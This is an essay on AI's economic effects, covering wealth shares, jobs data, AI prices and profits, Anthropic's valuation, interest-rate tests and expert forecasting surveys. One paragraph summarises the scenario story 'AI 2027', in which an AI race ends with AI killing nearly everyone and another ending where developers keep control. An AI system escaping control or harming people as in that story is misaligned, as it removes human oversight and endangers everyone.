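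Households between the middle and the top tenth own only 17% of publicly traded stock by value. Trammell and Patel's figures imply about 6% for this group, so estimates vary widely. Many of these households own homes, but housing has grown in value more slowly than businesses have. Many poorer households have almost no savings, so a stock market boom caused by automation would do very little for them. In a separate Federal Reserve survey in 2025, 31% of respondents lacked the cash for an emergency expense of $500 or more.

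### AI and employment

AI hasn't caused visible job losses across the economy. In July Barr said there was "little evidence of economy-wide job displacement from AI", citing a survey of corporate executives and a Federal Reserve study of job postings. But he saw some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to get certain jobs, and cited research by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic. By December, weekly claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in decades, according to International Business Times.

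Jobs can become scarce without many layoffs if companies stop hiring. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that companies never made, and lists AI as a possible cause.

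The 1.5 million is the difference between actual employment and an extrapolated trend line, so it depends on the slope of that line. For example, if growth in a group of 50 million jobs had slowed by 0.4 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons other than AI, about 1.4 million of the "missing" jobs in 2026 would not have existed even without AI. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it depends on the starting date. Daco points out that by April 2023 many companies had hired more people than they needed. ChatGPT was only five months old then, so AI can hardly have caused the first part of the decline, though it may be contributing now.

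Better evidence would come from comparing similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do. If AI were the cause, hiring should have fallen most in the jobs AI does best, and most sharply after it became able to do them, whereas high interest rates and earlier overhiring should have affected other office jobs too. The comparison could still miss people who moved into other occupations, or new jobs that exist because AI made a service cheaper.

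### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, the economist who estimated that inventors keep little of the value of their innovations, also studied whether progress in computing could push economic growth past a point where it accelerates sharply. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, his 2021 paper, proposes ways to check whether this is happening. The outcome depends on how easily information inputs, such as computers and software, can replace other inputs.

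An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income times its growth rate. If the stock of computers and software grows 20% a year and receives 5% of income, it adds one percentage point to growth. If it receives 60%, it adds 12 points. As with capital and labor, information's share of income rises as it gets more plentiful only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. In that case, growth speeds up.

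Three of Nordhaus's tests follow from this:

| Test | What Nordhaus found | US data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is growth accelerating? | No | Productivity growth is at its long-run average |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but slowly | Yes, and faster in the past year |
| Is information capital taking over from other capital? | Its share was rising, but slowly | Investment in AI servers has jumped |

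He concluded that a singularity was not near. The two shares were rising so slowly that it would take many decades to get there.

The first test is still negative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026; the average rate since 1947 is also 2.1%. Growth since late 2019 has been faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, but that cycle was unusually slow. Newsroom America reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but single quarters are very noisy. In the business sector, the rate rose from −1.0% in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.2% in the third.

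This test would also give little warning, because even an automated sector that doubled every year would hardly affect total growth while it was small.

The second test is positive if we count everything that labor doesn't receive as capital income. Since 2001 the labor share has fallen by about 0.36 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 5% in around 130 years, and at the past year's rate of 0.9 points, in just over 50. AGI could make the decline much faster, so these extrapolations are useful mainly for showing how far the economy is from the outcome in Trammell and Patel's essay. They also include the effects of tariffs and oil profits, which are not signs of automation.

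The third indicator has changed most. Roytburg cites census data, compiled by the economist Joseph Politano, showing that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026. That is about 1.4% of GDP. The test requires information capital to become most of the capital stock, which also includes houses, factories and roads, and it is still far from that even after a ninefold rise in purchases. Because servers quickly become obsolete, much of this spending will go to replacing them.

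### Signs that machines can make machines

Trammell and Patel's argument depends on capital being able to produce more capital without workers, and none of the three tests measures this directly. In an interview on Forethought's podcast, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. He told Patel that the capital share for US computer and electronic products is about 50% once work further down the supply chain is counted, which is a useful starting point.

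Suppose people receive half of what it costs to build a server, counting everyone from the miners to the engineers. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 1, doubling the machines with the same number of workers would produce only 41% more servers. If people received 5%, it would produce 93% more. A large fall in labor's share of the full cost of chips, robots and power plants would therefore be one good sign of self-replication. Market power can also lower labor's share, so we would also need to see hours of work per machine falling quickly.

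The return on new machines would be another sign of whether workers still limit what machines can produce. In the past, returns on capital have tended to fall when capital grew relative to labor. If the stock of machines grew much faster than the workforce for many years and the return on new machines stayed high, workers would no longer be the limit. The high returns Feroli describes aren't enough to show this, because they include profits from market power and from capital that companies already had.

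American factories don't show these signs yet. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output in durable manufacturing, which includes machinery and electronics, grew at an annual rate of 8.9% in the second quarter of 2026, but hours worked also grew, at a rate of 5.1%. Since late 2019, productivity in manufacturing as a whole has grown by only 0.5% a year, a quarter of its rate since 1987.

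US data could also wrongly suggest that capital is reproducing itself without workers. When an American company imports a $1 million server, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. The wages of the people who built the server appear in another country's statistics. Once the server is running in an American data center, most of the income it earns counts as US capital income. The US capital share could therefore rise a long way while the machines still depended on workers abroad. To find out whether capital was reproducing itself, statisticians would have to follow the supply chain across borders and count the work at every stage.

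## Market evidence: AI prices, profits, share values and interest rates

National statistics mix AI with everything else an economy produces, so company accounts and market prices give a closer view of how developers, their suppliers, businesses that use AI and consumers now divide its value. Chipmakers currently earn most of the profit, while consumers appear to get a good deal of value for little money.

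### Falling prices

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye worked out the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games over the past three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares earlier estimates, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

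Competition passes most of these savings on to users. If a developer's cost for a task drops from $1 to 10 cents, it can keep charging $1 only until a rival with similar costs offers the same work for 50 cents. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a new level of ability, and at under 5-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly. Open models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the leading models.

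Prices are low partly because investors cover the developers' losses, as one reader objected, but this can't explain much of the trend. OpenAI's costs are now about 2.1 times its revenue, so covering them with the same volume of sales would have required prices about 2.1 times as high. When prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall by that factor in under four months. Another reader pointed out that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results, so the cost of finished work probably falls more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score.

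### Developers and their suppliers

Developers can still take in more money while prices fall, because customers use more AI and move to better models. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI took in $10 billion, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, did far better than either:

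| Company, latest quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | +$0.67 |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$0.03 |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −$1.09 |

(The OpenAI figure leaves out stock-based pay. If Anthropic leaves out stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, it makes a profit of 15 cents per dollar.)

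Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to its suppliers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, almost 60% of its revenue. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

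AI developers compete for customers, which lowers their prices, and for chips, which raises their costs. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so its products sell for about four times what they cost to make. This fits the view in *Redistributive Policies* that hardware owners end up with the income. However, Nvidia's revenue is more than four times Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined. Its customers include companies with large profits from other businesses, and many customers are building ahead of demand. Part of Nvidia's profit therefore comes from spending in anticipation of AI earnings, and it would shrink if those earnings didn't arrive or if rival chips improved.

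AI developers can lose money overall while making a profit on each sale, because they spend heavily on research and on training the next model. They could cut that spending if they no longer had to keep up with competitors. A developer whose lead others couldn't close might make very large profits, so today's margins are a guide to profits after AGI only if competition survives.

### Businesses and consumers

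Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that businesses provide most of OpenAI's revenue. Their gain beyond the price they pay is hard to measure. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote that national productivity data had begun to show signs of AI, which he hadn't seen before. Even a large gain might not stay with the businesses. An accounting firm that uses $1,000 of AI to save $10,000 of staff time keeps the $9,000 only until other firms do the same and cut their fees. The gain then goes to the firm's clients.

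*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates what consumers gain from AI, using a method like that of the 2019 study of search engines. The researchers asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate how many users would keep their access at any given price.

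| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | About $3 | About $11 |
| Adult users in the United States | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For generative AI, it was $183 billion in July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. It had risen since March because there were more users, while the average value per user fell slightly. An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for four large AI companies.

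The large gap between the average and the median matters here. About 12% of respondents turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be only about $16 billion a year. So a minority of users receives most of the measured benefit, and the estimate depends heavily on how seriously we take their answers to a hypothetical question. (Capping them at $500 could also make the estimate too low.)

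Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion of revenue and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. But the $14.2 billion is a forecast from 2025 and covers only what consumers pay. Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion in one quarter of 2026, much of it from businesses. The comparison is reasonable for chatbots in 2025 and agrees with Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep little of the value of their inventions, but it doesn't describe the whole AI industry.

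Some of the surplus may not be a gain for society. Almost half of the respondents use AI at work. A freelance translator might refuse $500 to give up AI because rivals who kept it would take the clients, even if all translators would be better paid without it. The question also covers only what people gain as users, so it misses any wages they lose because employers use AI.

### What share prices can tell us

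A share's price depends on the profits investors expect the company to make. In early November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cited reports that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on November 19. They rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

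Anthropic's valuation is about 26 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors want a 10% return and profits never grow, Anthropic would need to make $175 billion a year in profit to justify the price, or about 17 times its current adjusted profit. This is a bold forecast, but it doesn't require AGI, since Nvidia's net income is already running at $260 billion a year.

Anthropic's valuation looks low if investors expect AGI to make developers' owners extremely rich. Suppose that in ten years world output is $1,000 trillion a year, roughly ten times today's, and Anthropic keeps 5% of it as profit. If investors then valued the company at ten times its yearly profit, it would be worth $500 trillion, or $193 trillion today when discounted at 10% a year. Its actual valuation is under 1% of that, so investors who valued it this way can't have put more than about a 1% chance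 on this outcome.

Investors may still have thought the chance of AGI was higher than 1%. They may have expected competition to pass nearly all the gains to users, or chip makers or landowners to get the profit instead. They may also have expected governments to tax the profit away, or property rights to collapse and leave shares worthless. A payment also matters less to someone who will be rich in any case, so investors may pay little for shares that do well only in a world of plenty. All of these lower the price, so nobody can tell from the price alone which of them investors had in mind.

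Share prices also change too quickly to reflect only beliefs about the distant future. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the offering and stood about 45% above that price by December 4. The company's value went from under $1.5 trillion to almost $2.2 trillion within days. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5. Reuters attributed that day's fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centers.

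Each of these worries is about profit rather than how useful AI will be. If a cheaper kind of chip appeared, Nvidia's shares would probably fall and AI users would gain. Britain's railways likewise stayed useful after their shares crashed.

### The interest-rate test

Interest rates might be a better guide to growth than share prices, since they don't depend on which companies profit. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow, if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone. Either belief should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The economists concluded that either AI with one of these effects was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

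The argument uses a standard formula:

$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the later paper by the same economists, calculates real rates using surveys of expected inflation in many countries. It finds that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates, which some earlier research had disputed.

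The test is much less sensitive when people are unsure. Suppose consumption grows 2% a year for ten years, after which growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30%. The same formula, applied to a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, gives these rates:

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

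If growth explodes, the holder of a 30-year bond will be so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of explosive growth therefore makes the bond worth about 10% less today, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points a year. A 10% chance of extinction has the same effect, since nobody would be there to collect.

Long-term rates are higher than they were when Chow and colleagues first wrote. Ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation now pay 2.95% a year above inflation (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year rate, before subtracting inflation, was 5.295% on November 23, up 0.62 percentage points in a year (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). If investors expect inflation of 2% to 2.5%, the real 30-year rate is around 3%. In the example, a 0.62-point rise would correspond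 to the probability of a jump going from zero to about 17%.

Some of the rise could indeed come from hopes for AI. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports this view from Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank. But there are several other explanations:

- AI companies and governments are selling far more bonds, and Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links this to the highest real borrowing costs in over a decade across major economies. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also puts the rise down to technology companies' debts.
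- Investors may trust US government debt less. Krugman (2026), in *Talking Interest Rates with Ricardo Caballero*, discusses whether it is still the ultimate safe asset.
- Inflation has been high, which can raise the 30-year rate without changing the real one.

Heavy borrowing also partly reflects optimism, since companies borrow to build data centers that they expect to be profitable. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, reports that the 30-year rate fell by 0.10 points when an AI scare hit markets on October 15, even though two inflation reports came out higher than expected, which should have raised it. Investors seem to expect AI to raise rates by strengthening the economy over the next few years, but not by producing growth anywhere near 30%.

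Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory because growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy a cure for aging in 2050, people might save more today, and interest rates could fall. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, since money is useful only in the futures they survive. And investors who think the market is wrong have little reason to bet against it if the bet would take decades to pay off, or would pay off only when they are already rich or dead.

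The formula also treats everyone as one person whose consumption grows with the economy. If the owners of capital received almost all the gains, most people would have no reason to borrow against higher future income, and those who expected to lose their jobs would try to save more. This extra saving could hold interest rates down even if everyone agreed that AGI was close.

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) finds that competition for the gains could instead push interest rates up. In his model, the wealthier a household is when AI arrives, the more of the AI labor it controls. Owning capital beforehand is therefore worth more than the income it brings, so people lend only at a high rate. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates have not yet risen this much, so investors either don't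 expect AI of this kind soon or don't believe that today's wealth will determine who controls it.

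## Surveys and scenario exercises: what experts expect

Market prices combine investors' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about competition, taxes and government debt. Survey researchers can ask about each of these separately, and about what would follow if AI became extremely capable. The most detailed survey of this kind is Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) called its results "the best set of estimates we have". Trammell, who expects full automation to direct nearly all income to capital owners, co-wrote the survey paper.

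### Three scenarios and two kinds of forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (about half from AI companies and half from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030:

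| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs | Household robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Half of those that take a person a day | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | 39% |
| Moderate | Rapid but incremental advances in largely automated labs | Almost all that take up to five days | Load a dishwasher in any US home at human speed | 47% |
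| Rapid | Years of research in months or days | Better than any human freelancer | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world | 14% |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a professional. The rapid scenario comes close to AGI, since it also includes AI that can match a very competent chief executive at running companies, and robots that can do the full range of factory work. But the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

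An unconditional forecast is what someone expects, all things considered. A conditional forecast assumes that a particular scenario happens. The two should fit together, because an unconditional forecast is roughly an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each scenario is. For yearly growth up to 2030, the median economist forecast 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one:

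$$0.39 \times 2.0\% + 0.47 \times 2.6\% + 0.14 \times 3.3\% \approx 2.5\%$$

The economists' unconditional median was also 2.5%, though medians don't have to combine this way. An economist who held these conditional forecasts and became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their growth forecast by only 0.8 percentage points.

### Forecasts for 2050

These are the median forecasts for 2050, with growth averaged over the previous five years:

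| | Growth per year | Labor force participation | Wealth of the richest tenth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the survey | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71% | 55.5% |
| Economists, unconditional | 2.5% | 58.3% | 75% | 50% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% | 45% |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% | 40% |

Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in participation in the rapid scenario to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, and the rest to demographics and other trends unrelated to AI. They see historical parallels for the economists' figures on growth, participation and wealth. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. But a labor share of 50% or 45% would be well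 below any value in the official series, which begins in 1947.

The economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% interval runs from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. A quarter of the AI experts gave a best guess for growth of 10% or more.

The AI experts expect faster growth than the economists but a smaller gain for the typical household. In the rapid scenario, they forecast a median household income of $95,000 in 2050, adjusted for inflation, while the economists forecast $100,000, which is only 24% above the 2023 level. Under the economists' growth forecasts, the economy would be about 2.3 times as large in 2050 as in 2025, so total pay would rise by nearly 90% even with labor's share down to 45%. Population growth explains some of the gap between total pay and median income. For the rest, either most of the extra pay would go to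 high earners, or the respondents forecast each statistic separately and stayed close to its past trend.

The sample is also small and may not be representative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the economists were "well-known" ones, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the published medians give more weight to experienced and American respondents. Without this weighting, the economists' forecast for participation in the rapid scenario would be 58% instead of 55%.

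### Why the growth forecasts stay near normal

The most common reason economists gave was that new technology spreads slowly. One wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others expected power plants, chips and data centers to limit growth, or expected trade wars, aging and lower immigration to offset it. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts thought scientific breakthroughs would outweigh these obstacles, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure.

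In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on jobs and productivity so far appear small.

Slow adoption is a strong argument about 2030 but a weaker one about 2050. The first growth question covers the period from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, which ends before AI reaches the abilities described in the scenarios. By 2050, companies would have had almost 20 years to adopt AI that was already as cheap and reliable as people, and that AI could help design the factories and power plants. The obstacles would have to last through most of that time to keep growth at 3.5%.

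Many respondents may have started from past growth rates and adjusted too little. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because the survey page showed a graph of past values beside each question. Machines have never been able to do nearly all work, so the history of US growth can't show how fast the economy would grow if they could. Past growth is a sensible starting point for someone who doubts that the scenario's AI would be used widely. But models in which output explodes after full automation predict much more than a small step up from the historical average, and no group's median forecast came near 30% a year.

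A median can also hide very different views of the future. One superforecaster gave −100% as the low end of the range for growth, because they saw a 40% chance of human extinction if AGI arrived. An economist thought growth might reach 20%, limited partly by people's capacity to consume.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable it will become. In forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, disagreement about what happens within a given scenario accounts for 19% of the variation, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had instead argued that people disagree mostly about how capable AI will become.

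The 2050 results don't refute Cunningham, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until then can still disagree about AI in 2045, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. One respondent expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 under every scenario. The 2030 figures, 16% and 0.3%, are better evidence, although respondents may still have pictured different abilities under the same label.

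Answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the difference to the time it takes to deploy AI. But Grace and colleagues asked respondents in both questions to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt, so the extra decades apparently came from asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks".

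*AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports a Financial Times poll in which 54% of 94 economists expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. But "significantly" is so vague that an economist who expects half a percentage point of extra growth and one who expects ten points could both agree.

### The milestones and AI in December 2026

AI has already surpassed parts of the slow scenario, four years early. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

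In software, AI has done some projects much larger than the moderate scenario's five-day jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. But a translation starts from a working program, and the moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all five-day jobs reliably. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

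The rapid scenario is further away. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars of computing to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Slow progress in robotics could also keep AI from reaching this scenario. When respondents departed from the scenario descriptions, they most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. By 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in mathematics but only the slow one in housework.

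A 39% chance of the slow scenario now looks too high. Opinion may have begun to shift by February 2026, when another expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, though the two panels contained different people. The February panel forecast growth in that scenario of 3.0% for 2030 and 4.0% for 2050, close to the main survey's 3.3% and 3.5%. So evidence of more capable AI might raise economists' expectations for AI substantially without changing their expectations for the economy much.

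The labor share has fallen faster than the economists expected. They forecast 54.3% for the start of 2030, or 52% in the rapid scenario, but it had already reached 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Data revisions may explain part of the difference. Oil prices, tariffs and inflation explain much of the recent fall, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign that the rapid scenario had arrived early.

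### Views on policy

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. These are the shares of economists and the public who supported five of them:

| Policy | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 64% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
| Tax on electricity used for AI | 31% | 55% |
| Guaranteed job for any adult | 14% | 57% |

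(The sixth was a large federal program to speed up AI research.) Economists expected the basic income to lower labor force participation by two percentage points but not to change growth. Many also disliked the 15% sales tax that would pay for it.

These answers are a poor guide to what economists would support after AGI, because the question about support didn't assume any scenario. Retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for, and several economists doubted that it could keep up with rapid automation. Some respondents thought a basic income would become inevitable in the rapid scenario. Economists can also expect fairly normal growth and still want governments to prepare for something worse. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that in July hundreds of them called for immediate action.

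### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, people assume a future and work out what it would be like. At Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters considered three possible levels of AI capability in 2030. At the highest, AI could do all cognitive work better than people and replace them in nearly every job. Participants wrote about life at each level, drew diagrams of causes and effects, and made numerical forecasts. For the highest level, some described unemployment of 40% and governments paying a basic income. Most expected wealth to concentrate among capital owners, technology companies and skilled professionals.

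Their numerical forecasts for 2030 were much more moderate, with 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a stable labor share. The essays and forecasts are consistent because only the essays assumed very capable AI. In a debate about the labor share, participants first argued for a rise or a fall, but most came to expect little change by 2030. That agreement is weaker evidence than 30 independent forecasts would be, since everyone had heard the same arguments.

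Other exercises use a model to turn assumptions into numbers. In the extreme scenario that Anthropic published in September 2026, growth reaches 15% by 2030 and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey also put the labor share at 45% in their rapid scenario, but only in 2050, and with growth of 3.5%. (The two use different measures of the labor share, so the falls are easier to compare than the levels.)

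*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three coauthors, is a story with two endings. In one, companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down and keep control of AI. Robots become common, and a basic income and foreign aid end poverty. People who held the right AI investments become billionaires or trillionaires, and ordinary people are even less able to afford Manhattan penthouses.

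In this second ending, all three accounts of who gains are true at once: owners pull far ahead, most people get richer, and ordinary goods become plentiful. But the richest investors have less power than the small group that controls the AI systems. The story doesn't explain why that group would keep paying for everyone else, which is the main question in Kulveit and colleagues' argument about political power.

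### Why a vivid story is not a probability

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion is only one of many possible reasons for a suspension.

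If a scenario about AI needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only an 11% chance of coming true. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo thought AGI was about as likely to come after 2028 as before it, so he didn't expect events to follow the scenario's dates exactly.

Scenarios are more useful for finding weaknesses. The Federal Reserve tests each year whether large banks could survive an imaginary recession, without needing to know how likely that recession is. Barr used AI scenarios in a similar way in his July speech. In February, his *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (Barr, 2026) described a job market with almost no job creation and few layoffs, which he thought could be especially vulnerable to shocks. If AI caused a wave of layoffs in such a market, the people laid off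 would find few openings.

The same method can test policies for sharing the gains. A government can see that a public fund with broad holdings is safer than one that owns only AI developers, even without knowing who will end up with the profits. An outcome can still be likely when each scenario leading to it is improbable, because many different sequences of events could leave a few people owning most of the capital.

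## The limits of forecasting across a structural change

How much to trust an expert's forecast for 2050 depends partly on how well experts have predicted events decades ahead. Very few researchers have checked, and recent tests of forecasts about AI cover only a few years.

### Forecasts made ten or more years ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had graded large, varied collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but he learned little from any of them. Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes instead, and people could cite Keynes's predictions for 2030 as evidence either that such forecasting works or that it fails.

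Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It's unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done badly if they were 90% sure of each one, but not if they were 50% sure. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so it's hard to know how difficult the questions were.

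The best evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The last forecast periods ended in 2022.

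| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 13 in 1988, 34 in 1997 | 34 in 1997 |
| Experts on the topic | 4 in 1988, 11 in 1997 | 9 |
| 25-year questions | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 | 9 |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

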